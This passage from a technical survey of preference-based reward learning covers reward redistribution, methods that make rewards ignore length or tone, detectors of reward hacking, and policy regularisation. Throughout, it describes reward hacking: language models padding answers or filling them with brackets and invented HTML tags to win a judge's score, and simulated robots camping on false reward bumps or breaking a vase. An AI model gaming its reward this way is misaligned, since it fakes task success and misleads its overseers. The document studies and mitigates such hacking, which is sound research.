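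By contrast, *PRIMT* (2025), which learns from the judgements of large pretrained models, found that its baselines produced noisy or highly variable rewards along a trajectory even where they ranked whole trajectories correctly. Flat and noisy rewards can both fit the same comparisons, so an engineer should plot the learned reward over a few segments before deciding what to correct. Methods that set importance-based targets can in principle correct either fault, because they raise some rewards and lower others.

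Weights that a transformer learns from the labels have proved less dependable. In tests for *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards from the Preference Transformer did worse than those from a plain network that processes one step at a time. On the Hopper robot, the plain network's reward followed each jump, landing and fall. The transformer's reward barely responded to them, and over the first 600 steps it oscillated with a period of 200 steps. The paper also reports that transformer rewards fail on trajectories longer than those in training, because the network was never trained on such late positions. Hindsight PRIOR is less exposed to this fault because its transformer only supplies targets during training, and the agent receives its rewards from an ordinary network.

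### Redistribution after the reward model is trained

Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and redistribute its output while the agent or language model trains. *RED* (2024) does this for chatbots, whose reward models normally score only the finished answer. It scores the answer after every token, roughly a word or part of one, and rewards each token with the change in score. If the prompt scores 0.1 and the scores after the next three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. As in RUDDER, individual rewards can be negative, and the total equals the final score minus the prompt's score. The reward model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for partial answers may be unreliable.

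*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) redistributes the advantage, which is the amount by which an answer did better or worse than expected. It multiplies each token's share by

(1 − β) + β q_t / q̄,

where q_t is the token's relevance, q̄ is the average relevance in the answer and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, relevance scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 give multipliers of 0.7, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.7. They average 1, so the answer keeps its total credit, and even an irrelevant token keeps half its share. Hindsight PRIOR's targets correspond to β = 1, with no such minimum. The same mixture could soften them, which would limit the damage when an importance score is wrong.

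*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict an episode's return, then computes a reward for each step from the attention weights and the values they multiply. It does not require these rewards to add up to a fixed total. RUDDER's guarantee does not cover them because it depends on the new rewards having the same total as the original ones, so an agent that maximises them may learn a policy that does not maximise the original return.

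## Making the reward ignore features that should not matter

A chatbot's reward model usually reads a prompt with a finished response and gives a single score. Penalties on neighbouring states are hard to apply here because responses do not follow one another in time and texts have no natural distance between them. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page, and a paraphrase can change every sentence without changing the meaning. Engineers find it easier to name features that should not affect the score, such as length, a flattering tone or bullet points, and to require the reward to stay the same when only those features change.

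As in the three-room flat, different reward models can fit the labels equally well. Suppose the preferred response in every training pair is both more accurate and 100 words longer. A reward model that adds 1 for accuracy and one that adds 0.01 per word both predict a reward gap of 1, giving a preference loss of 0.313. A language model trained on the second reward model learns to pad its answers.

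### Listing the shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call such features shortcuts and try to remove several at once. Their method, PRISM, starts from a list of shortcuts and measures each one. A program computes length and lexical diversity (the share of tokens that are unique), and the language model GPT-4o scores each response from 0 to 10 for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is a strange feature to include, because it is most of what people want from a chatbot.

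The theory behind PRISM treats changes such as lengthening a response or altering its tone as a group of operations. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Averaging a kernel over all the operations gives a group-invariant kernel, whose value stays the same whichever operations act on the two responses. That average is intractable, so the training loss uses measured features instead:

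K = Σ α_j exp(−‖Φ_j(y_w) − Φ_j(y_l)‖² / ω_j²).

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and Φ_j(y) is the value of feature j. The width ω_j sets how fast similarity falls, and the weights α_j sum to 1. This practical kernel is not invariant in the sense of the theory, since lengthening one response changes it. It equals 1 when the two responses have identical shortcut features and approaches 0 when they differ greatly in all of them. For each pair, the loss is

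−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l) − λ₁K),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a reward gap into a probability. Each batch of responses adds a second term,

λ₂ Σ corr(r, Φ_j)²,

the squared correlation between the rewards and each feature.

The kernel term pushes the model toward a slightly larger reward gap on pairs whose shortcut features match. The effect is small because both multipliers rise only from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then fall to 0.06. For a matched pair with a gap of 1, λ₁ = 0.1 raises the gradient from 0.269 to 0.289, which gives the pair about 7% more influence. This helps because the model has to learn the labels of matched pairs from other features.

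The correlation term is what makes the reward vary less with length. If responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation between reward and length is 1. Halving every reward leaves the correlation at 1, so training cannot reduce this penalty by shrinking the reward, as it can with a penalty on squared differences. But if the same responses get rewards of 4, 1, 1 and 4, the correlation is 0, so the term does not penalise them even though they depend on length.

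On RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, PRISM scored 87.8%. The best earlier method scored 87.0%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size averaged 84.7% over the four categories (the printed total, 83.6%, does not match the category scores). On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences of style, PRISM scored 71.0% against 70.1% for the best rival, though the rivals had different training data. PRISM's rewards there had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary model's correlated strongly with length. But PRISM ranked only 46.9% of the benchmark's hard pairs correctly, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so something in those pairs still misleads the model despite the near-zero correlations.

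### Discarding what does not predict the label

A list contains only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to do without one. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through an information bottleneck. An encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several numbers, the program draws the numbers at random from those distributions, and a small network computes the reward from them. Training maximises

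log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) − β Σ KL,

where the sum covers both responses and KL measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed one centred on zero. If the fixed distribution is a standard normal, each number contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). Information about the response therefore has a price. Suppose one number records length, with μ = 1 for the longer response, μ = −1 for the shorter one and s = 1 for both. It contributes ½ + ½ = 1, which costs 0.1 if β is 0.1. Keeping that number pays only if it lowers the preference loss by more than 0.1.

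InfoRM is thus based on the assumption that features which do not help predict preferences should not affect the reward. This is a good way to discard accidental detail, but a shortcut that predicts the labels well can still get through the bottleneck. If annotators usually chose the longer response, for example, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck can keep it.

Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with an ordinary reward model on four language models and four benchmarks that differ from the training data. InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. On test data resembling the training set, the two were about equal, though InfoRM was slightly worse for two of the language models. The gains on RM-Bench were only 0.4 to 1.2 points. This may be because the bottleneck removes noise more easily than predictive shortcuts, but the benchmarks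 also differ in other ways.

The bottleneck has a second use, as a detector of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues collect responses from the language model before reinforcement learning and compute the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of their encodings. For a later response with encoding z, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)),

which measures deviation in units of the usual spread. If a number normally varies by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 5. When the encodings follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a deviation at least that large. The program flags responses for which this probability is below a threshold such as 0.01. With two independent numbers, that means any D above 3.03. The proportion flagged is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, and about 1% of ordinary responses should exceed the threshold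 by chance.

To check the score, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of common signs of hacking (excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and wordy or repetitive text) and asked it to identify hacked responses. These responses were consistently outliers in InfoRM's encodings, but not reliably in those of an ordinary reward model. MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply as hacking began. But the score measures unfamiliarity, so it could also flag a good response of a new kind, and it would miss a hack whose encoding looks normal. InfoRM still showed some hacking on prompts about harmful requests. Miao and colleagues reduced this by penalising the distance while training the policy.

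### Edits that preserve the meaning

One can also test invariance directly, by editing a response and scoring it again. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a ranking that flips although the meaning has not changed:

r(y_w) > r(y_l), but r(y′_w) < r(y′_l),

where y′ is an edited version that keeps the substance of y, and people would still prefer the same response. The edits include paraphrases aimed at the words to which the score is most sensitive and stock phrases of caution or approval added to the end. For a reward model trained on deliberately corrupted data, they also include a trigger word in the prompt.

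Whether rewording flips a ranking depends on the gap between the scores as well as on how much they change. If the scores are 1.00 and 0.90, changes of 0.06 in opposite directions flip the ranking. If they are 3 and 0, changes of 1 leave it intact, although a policy could gain a point from rewording alone. The size of the change matters more for reward hacking, and training could reduce it by penalising the squared difference between r(y) and r(y′), where y′ is a rewording of y, much as augmentation losses do for image rewards. The 2026 work looks for signs of instability inside the reward model and does not retrain it.

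It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. A penalty on large feature values makes the list sparse, and a second layer learns to reconstruct the original activations from it. Because each feature is active only occasionally, features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

A small classifier then learned to distinguish edited pairs whose ranking had flipped from unedited pairs, using the differences between the two responses' features. For paraphrases of safety-related responses scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 50.9% using the raw activations, which is no better than guessing. The classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising edited text, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and the unedited responses came from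 other sources. Comparing the flipped pairs with paraphrased pairs whose ranking did not flip would be more informative.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tests two repairs. Feature steering suppresses the features that edits raise most. Residual correction adds a learned adjustment to the score, trained to restore the ranking of edited pairs while a squared penalty keeps adjustments to unedited responses near zero. On the same 8-billion-parameter model and safety data, with only flipped pairs in the test, the results were:

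| Repair | Stock phrases: rankings restored | Paraphrases: rankings restored | Unedited rankings still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature steering | 25.2% | 29.5% | 83.9% and 85.8% |
| Residual correction | 81.3% | 20.5% | 96.1% and 93.8% |

The last column gives the figures for the stock-phrase and paraphrase repairs. A correction can learn the effect of stock phrases because it is concentrated. Paraphrases spread small changes over many words. Most of the rankings they flipped stayed wrong even though the classifier could detect them, so finding an instability is evidently much easier than recovering the right score.

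### Using the person's reason

People give more information when they explain why they prefer an example than when they only choose one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot arms. In one set of tasks, the robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one is always red, so the labels cannot separate size from colour. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds the reason "the cube is larger".

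A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable encoder turns the robot's trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

φ_∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_⊥ = φ − φ_∥.

Each part has its own reward, r_∥ = φ_∥·θ and r_⊥ = φ_⊥·θ. The preference loss uses only r_∥, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. The equality version adds the variation penalty

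(r_⊥(A) − r_⊥(B))²,

which pushes everything else about the two trajectories towards equal rewards. For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), with trajectory A encoded as (2, 1) and B as (0, −1). The total rewards are 2.2 and −0.6. Of the gap of 2.8, the reason accounts for 1.6 and the remainder for 1.2, so the penalty is 1.44. A looser version only encourages the gap in r_∥ to exceed the gap in r_⊥. Both versions also limit r_∥'s share of the reward, to stop the whole reward from moving into it.

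The split alone does not give ψ the meaning "larger". With one task, the encoder could record redness along ψ and satisfy every term. Training on several tasks makes this harder, because the larger cube is red when the robot picks or pulls and blue when it places or pushes, while the reason stays the same. Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs in which they had swapped the colours. In a further test, the background colour gave away the preferred trajectory during training and misled the model afterwards. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three seeds for the cube tasks:

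| Test after the swap | No reasons | Equality version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, trained on 2 tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| Pick, trained on 4 tasks | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.600 |
| Pull, trained on 4 tasks | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Pick from images, 4 tasks | 0.533 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Push, background swapped | 0.367 | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Push around a wall, background swapped | 0.227 | 0.760 | 0.900 |

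The benefit is largest with images, where colour is easiest to exploit. The equality version works better in the cube test, where the compared trajectories differ in little except which cube the robot handles. In the background test, a preference could have any of several reasons and the trajectories differ in many legitimate ways. Forcing all the unstated differences to zero does some damage there, so the looser version works better.

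Not every label needs a reason. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the two-task Pick test was still 0.783, compared with 0.540 for a model trained on that task without reasons. However, a program generated all the reasons from the true reward. A person may give a reason that is vague or incomplete, or only one of several, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward to ignore part of what that person wanted.

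### Dividing one score among tokens

A single score for a whole response also makes it hard to learn which part of the response led to it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed using the reward model's attention weights to spread the score over the tokens. Each token receives the score times its weight, the same arithmetic that Hindsight PRIOR uses for its targets.

Token credit divides a response's score among its tokens without changing the score. If padding raises the score from 2 to 3, the tokens share a total of 3. This can make learning faster, but it does not make the reward ignore any feature. The weights come from a network trained on preferences, so they reflect what that network used to score the response. Hindsight PRIOR instead takes its weights from a forward model and uses them to change the reward model. The earlier doubts about reading attention as importance also apply to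 token credit.

The newer *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) uses information about the correct answer to assign credit to longer segments of text, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training on such text normally gives every token an equal share of the final reward. RREDCoT splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces, starting with the most predictable, until it reaches a chosen number of segments. After each segment, it measures the probabilities that the language model assigns to a reference answer and to a reference solution. The segment's credit is the change in these two probabilities, as in RUDDER.

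Suppose the two probabilities add up to 0.1 at the start and to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 after three segments. The changes are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.1, and dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.2, 1 and −0.2. Ielanskyi and colleagues' guarantee that the best policy stays the same requires the shares to sum to 1. In their main experiment, though, they divided by the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm). That gives 0.14, 0.71 and −0.14, which add up to 0.71, so the guarantee fails whenever some segment has negative credit.

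A 4-billion-parameter model trained with RREDCoT answered correctly in 90.8% of attempts at problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 85.0% when trained with equal shares. RREDCoT also did better on the 2026 problems (47.5% against 44.2%) but worse on the 2025 problems (58.3% against 60.0%). Its training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training with equal shares, and the simpler method was not given the extra computation.

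Ielanskyi and colleagues distinguish credit, which depends on what earned the reward, from attribution, which depends only on what produced the text. They found that attribution scores computed by leaving out one segment at a time correlated strongly with the gradients training already uses, so weighting tokens by these scores would be largely redundant. They suspect the same is true of attention weights but did not test them.

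### When length should count

Suppose a user asks for a detailed explanation of a heat pump. One response covers the whole cycle in 600 words, the other gives a correct summary in 80, and the user prefers the longer one because it is more detailed. Detail takes space, so a reward that does not vary with length may also fail to favour detail. Nobody has run all these methods on such a case, but their formulas suggest what would happen.

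PRISM's correlation term treats a prompt that asks for a long answer like any other prompt. If 5% of training pairs have such prompts, scoring those pairs as ties instead of with a gap of 1 adds only 0.019 to the average preference loss, while removing a strong correlation between reward and length can reduce the correlation term by up to 0.1. Training may therefore remove the justified preference for long answers along with the unjustified one. Replacing length in the correlation term with the difference from the length requested would avoid this.

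InfoRM could learn that length matters when the prompt asks for detail, since its encoder can take the prompt into account. It would keep that distinction only if such prompts were common enough for the improvement in predicting preferences to outweigh the penalty for retaining information. If the original language model gave mostly short answers, the outlier score might also flag a long answer to such a prompt.

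Under the definition of preference instability, a change of ranking here would rightly not count as a fault, because cutting the explanation to 80 words removes substance and so changes its meaning. Feature steering is less precise, because it suppresses the same features, including any that also indicate thoroughness, for every prompt.

With ReCouPLe, the outcome would depend on the reason the user gives. If she says "it explains every step", the reward may vary with detail. If she says "it is accurate", which is true of both responses, the equality version would push the reward model to attribute her choice to accuracy and reduce the effect of the difference in detail, even though that difference decided her choice.

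## What a flatter reward does to policy learning and reward hacking

A variation penalty can remove random differences in reward that slow learning, remove differences that the agent needs in order to learn, or change which plan earns the most. If the agent trains until it finds the highest-earning plan, only the last of these effects changes the result. Most experiments stop earlier, so the speed of learning also affects their results.

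### Noise in the returns

An agent learns which of two actions is better by trying both and comparing the returns. Errors in the learned reward make this harder if the agent passes through different states on each trial. Suppose a trial visits 25 states, and the reward model's errors in those states are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors then give each return a standard deviation of 0.3 × √25 = 1.5. To estimate the difference between the two actions with a standard error of 0.25, the agent needs 72 trials of each. If a penalty halves the errors, it needs 18 trials of each.

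The reduction in noise depends on which states the penalty groups together. In the earlier calculation, smoothing spread an error in one state's reward over neighbouring states but kept the group's total error the same. If every trial visits the whole group, each return therefore contains the same error as before. Returns become less noisy only if a trial visits some states in a group and misses others.

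### A signal strong enough to learn from

Flattening can also slow learning, even if the reward model still ranks everything correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this for language models. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the variance of the reward over responses that the current policy would give. It equals

½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

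where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. A penalty on squared reward differences, averaged evenly over such pairs, is therefore a penalty on twice the reward variance.

They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. When the variance is low, the gradient that updates the policy is small, and so are its higher derivatives, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. For example, suppose the policy gives four responses equally often, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The variance is 0.25. Compressing the rewards to 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 keeps their order but lowers the variance to 0.01. The minimum time then rises by a factor of 2.9, though the actual slowdown can be larger.

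Multiplying the rewards back up would undo this compression, and engineers commonly normalise rewards this way. But normalising doesn't help when a penalty has flattened some differences much more than others. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

Their main experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the target reward and labelled the training pairs for the others. The reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the policy itself:

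| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half of them | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| None of them | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Target reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Target reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed target ranked every pair correctly, but the language model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the less accurate models worked better than the target reward itself. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in target reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and flat, so they may not hold for reward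 models in general.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. Because that model was inaccurate, the target reward did not rise to match.

Because the theorem applies to any reward function, low reward variance delays harmful changes in the policy as well as useful ones. An agent trained on a reward flattened by a variation penalty may hack less after 1,000 updates only because its policy has changed less. A fairer test of the penalty would train each agent until its predicted reward has risen by the same amount, relative to the initial spread of rewards.

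The result does not transfer directly to robots, because it concerns policies that choose from a finite set of tokens and receive one reward per response. If something similar holds for robots, differences in total reward between trajectories should matter most. A penalty that evens out the rewards within each trajectory without changing their total would leave those differences intact.

### The same penalty removes one hack and causes another

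An invented example shows how smoothing changes the best plan. It uses the closed form from the section on the reward loss, with λw = 3, two neighbours and no discounting. A state whose reward stood out by Δ keeps 0.4Δ, and each neighbour gets 0.3Δ.

In the first task, the robot has time either to reach a goal worth 5 or to spend 20 steps at a spot where the reward model wrongly gives 0.3 per step. Staying at the spot earns 6, so the robot stays there. After smoothing, the spot gives 0.12 per step, or 2.4 in total, and the robot goes to the goal.

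In the second task, each step has a reward of −1. The short route takes five steps and knocks over a vase, for which the reward model correctly subtracts another 4, giving a total of −9. A detour of seven steps totals −7, so the robot takes the detour. Smoothing reduces the vase penalty from 4 to 1.6, which raises the short route's total to −6.6, so the robot now takes that route and breaks the vase. The short route's total under the target reward is still −9, so the variation penalty has caused reward hacking.

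This happens only if both routes avoid the vase's neighbours, which now have a penalty of −1.2 each. If the short route crossed one of them, it would earn −7.8, and if it crossed both, it would earn −9 as before. The robot would take the detour in either case. The danger is therefore greatest when the regularisation penalty ties a harmful state to similar-looking states off the robot's path.

Now suppose λ is 3 and the importance scores are 0.9 for the vase and 0 for its neighbours. The weight w is then 0.1, so λw is 0.3, and the vase keeps a penalty of −2.74. The short route earns −7.74, so the detour is again the better route.

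| Penalty | 20 steps at the bump (goal earns 5) | Short route (detour earns −7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6: hack | −9: vase safe |
| λw = 3 for both | 2.4: no hack | −6.6: vase broken |
| λw = 3 for the bump, 0.3 for the vase | 2.4: no hack | −7.74: vase safe |
| λw = 0.3 for both | 4.11: no hack | −7.74: vase safe |

As the last row shows, a weaker penalty without importance scores also solves both problems. Any λw between 0.11 and 1 works. Importance scores become necessary if the false bump is larger. A bump of 0.6 yields a reward of 12 over 20 steps, and a uniform penalty brings that below 5 only if λw exceeds 2.33, but the vase is safe only if λw stays below 1. The importance-weighted penalty lowers the bump's total to 4.8 and keeps the vase safe. This method cannot fix a bump of 0.8, because smoothing over three states leaves at least a third of it, which yields 5.33 over the same 20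 steps.

### Experiments that measured hacking

Verma and Metcalf report returns and success rates for their importance-based methods but do not report on reward hacking, and their tasks were not designed to elicit it. No one seems to have published a test of an importance-weighted penalty on a benchmark designed for that purpose.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests a related method by Metcalf and colleagues (2024), which trains the reward model's internal representation to capture the environment's dynamics. In a small grid where an agent should water tomatoes, it did worse than the same preference-learning method without the dynamics. The researchers suspect that the representation did not hold enough information for learning the reward. The test used one toy environment and no importance scores, so it provides little evidence about a variation penalty,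 but it suggests that knowledge of the dynamics does not necessarily prevent reward hacking.

The same work's own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), limits where a reward may change. It starts from a reward that a person wrote by hand and learns a correction g, so the repaired reward is r_hand + g. The researchers tested it on four tasks in which the hand-written reward leads to hacking:

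| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp with autonomous cars |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stands at a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

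In each round, PBRR trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, which may be quite poor. The preference loss alone does not determine how to correct a mistake. Suppose the hand-written reward gives the agent's trajectory 10 and the reference trajectory 4, but the person prefers the reference. The correction could add 7 to the reference trajectory or subtract 7 from the agent's. PBRR penalises the squared correction to the preferred trajectory, so adding 7 to the reference incurs a penalty of 49 before weighting, while subtracting 7 from the agent's trajectory incurs none. If the hand-written reward ranks the two trajectories as the person does, PBRR penalises corrections to both. Both penalties apply to the total correction along a trajectory, so changes that cancel out within it are not penalised.

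PBRR thus assumes that the hand-written reward is mostly right and its errors are mainly rewards set too high. If the engineer had written −4 for breaking the vase, PBRR, unlike a variation penalty, would have no reason to weaken that number unless a comparison contradicted it.

A program labelled the trajectories using the target reward, with some random errors. In all four tasks, PBRR matched or beat every other method tested, including standard preference learning and methods that keep the agent close to the reference policy. With nine random seeds, it was significantly better than each of them in at least one round in every task except traffic. It was more stable in three of the tasks. Under some of the other methods, performance fell after new comparisons were added, then recovered, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy.

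When the researchers removed both penalties, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks. In the tomato grid, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes, and the preference loss alone raised the reward for visiting those three until the agent stopped exploring elsewhere. Removing just one penalty hurt performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The choice of comparisons also mattered. Rival repair methods that used PBRR's loss still fell short in every task except traffic. Using an untrained reference policy made little difference, but when a random network replaced the hand-written reward in the tomato grid, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance.

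Standard preference learning failed in the tomato grid in a way that smoothing would probably not correct. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was positive whenever the agent entered a tomato's square, although the target reward counts only the first visit. The agent stayed on one square. Smoothing removes a hack like this only if some better plan then earns more. Suppose the square gives 1 per step and its two neighbours give 0. With λw = 3, the square would give 0.4 and each neighbour 0.3, so staying on the square would still earn the most.

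### Regularising the policy instead

Language-model developers usually limit drift from a reference model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is the policy's KL divergence from the reference, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning, multiplied by a coefficient β. Training code estimates the divergence by sampling a response from the current policy and subtracting the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference from the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.01, the difference is about 3.0. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward for that response by about 0.3.

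According to Lambert, most implementations used a KL penalty as of 2026, but most reward models had no regularisation beyond the preference loss. He adds that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the reference but can require more training.

If training finds the best policy under this penalty, that policy's odds of choosing one plan over another are the reference policy's odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first plan's predicted return minus the second's. In the first invented task, the bump earned 6 and the goal 5, so the gap is 1. Suppose the reference policy chooses the bump once for every 100 times it chooses the goal. With β = 1, the odds of choosing the bump rise from 0.01 to 0.027, so hacking stays rare. With β = 0.1, they rise to 220, and the agent almost always hacks.

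The KL penalty can also hide damage that smoothing has done. In the vase task, smoothing gave the short route an advantage of 0.4. If the reference policy takes that route once for every 100 detours, the odds of the short route against the detour become 0.015 with β = 1 and 0.55 with β = 0.1. In the second case, the robot breaks the vase in about 35% of attempts. An engineer who checked the smoothed reward only with β = 1 could easily miss the problem.

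*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation in reverse. It compares a language model's responses before and after training to reconstruct the reward that would explain the change. A sparse autoencoder then splits this reward into features, and the method marks those that add unusually much to the reward of known hacked responses. Further training can ignore or penalise those features. The paper reports that its features identify hacked responses with over 90% precision, and that the repaired models stay within 3% of the original's capabilities. Like the methods that make a reward ignore length or tone, *IR³* targets particular features, but it needs examples of the hack first.

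Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regularise the policy in another way. They maximise

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J(φ) is its expected predicted reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how much the expected reward changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. This differs from the gradient penalties used in reward learning, which measure how much the reward changes between nearby inputs. Gradient regularisation leaves every bump in the reward where it is, but makes the agent less likely to settle on a narrow one.

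Suppose a policy has a single parameter, and its expected reward has two bell-shaped peaks, a narrow one with height 1.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and a broad one with height 1 and standard deviation 1. Moving the parameter by 0.1 from the top of a peak lowers the expected reward by 0.47 on the narrow peak and by only 0.005 on the broad one. The gradient is zero at the top of both, so a penalty on the squared gradient acts on the way up. One standard deviation from the top, the squared gradient is 53 on the narrow peak and 0.37 on the broad one. A variation penalty would instead change the peaks themselves.

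Ackermann and colleagues argue that narrow peaks in a learned reward are likely to be errors. If similar responses have similar true quality, a reward that differs sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. Variation penalties also assume that similar responses have similar true quality. Ackermann and colleagues' proof covers policies that choose a continuous action with Gaussian noise, not language models that choose tokens.

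They also found supporting evidence in a summarisation task, where they periodically replaced the KL penalty's reference with the current policy. Within each phase between replacements, the gradient shrank after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's preference loss on the policy's own responses fell with it. Ten such phases have the same theoretical optimum as a KL penalty a tenth as strong, but simply weakening the penalty did not work as well. The path that training takes therefore seems to matter, as well as the theoretical optimum.

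The comparison with an ordinary KL penalty covered three kinds of reward. In the first column below, a reward model scored general responses, and the figures show how often a language-model judge preferred them to reference responses. The other columns show accuracy on school mathematics problems, with the reward coming from either a fixed rule or a small language model acting as judge:

| Training | General responses, 3B model | Mathematics, rule, 1.5B model | Mathematics, judge, 1.5B model |
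|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The last column shows the clearest hacking. Without regularisation, accuracy fell to 1.9%. In a similar run with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell, and the model filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as the hacking began. Over three random seeds, that smaller model reached 41.0% accuracy with gradient regularisation and 24.2% with a KL penalty.

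The results for general responses are less direct evidence about hacking, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early according to its win rate on the training prompts, which protects every method from late collapse. The method also adds little computing time. In one mathematics experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

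Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method, gradient regularisation, may favour a broad false peak in the reward, though they did not see this happen. Adding a variation penalty would smooth the reward, making a false peak lower but wider, so gradient regularisation might no longer steer the agent away from it. Nobody seems to have tested the two together.

### Small bumps and stronger optimisers

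A stronger optimiser may find and exploit bumps that a weaker one would miss. In the invented task, the robot earned only 2.4 from the smoothed bump because it stayed there for only 20 steps. An agent that found a way to stay for 42 steps would earn 5.04, more than it would for reaching the goal, so the smoothing would only have delayed the hack.

A more thorough search also finds larger errors. Suppose that after smoothing, the reward model's errors across states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest error averages 0.08 among ten states and 0.24 among a million. An agent that stays for 20 steps in a state with an error of 0.24 earns about 4.9, almost as much as it would for reaching the goal. Real errors are not independent, especially after smoothing, but the highest one still tends to rise as the agent searches more states.

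Smoothing might even make a false bump easier to find. Before smoothing, the rewards in neighbouring states did not hint at the bump. Afterwards, each neighbour gives 0.09 and the bump gives 0.12, so an agent that reaches a neighbour is rewarded for staying nearby and can follow the rising reward to the bump. Lambert remarks that reinforcement learning is increasingly likely to exploit a reward function when it is a smooth surface, but he offers no experiment to support this. Smoothing also lowers the bump, which makes it less worth finding, so the net effect is uncertain.

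There is better evidence that longer training can expose errors that shorter training did not. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that split a set of preference labels in two and trained a reward model on each half. A language model trained with one of these reward models at first scored higher on both, but after about 150,000 training samples, its gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Razin and colleagues likewise found that with an imperfect reward model, the target reward eventually levelled off and could fall.

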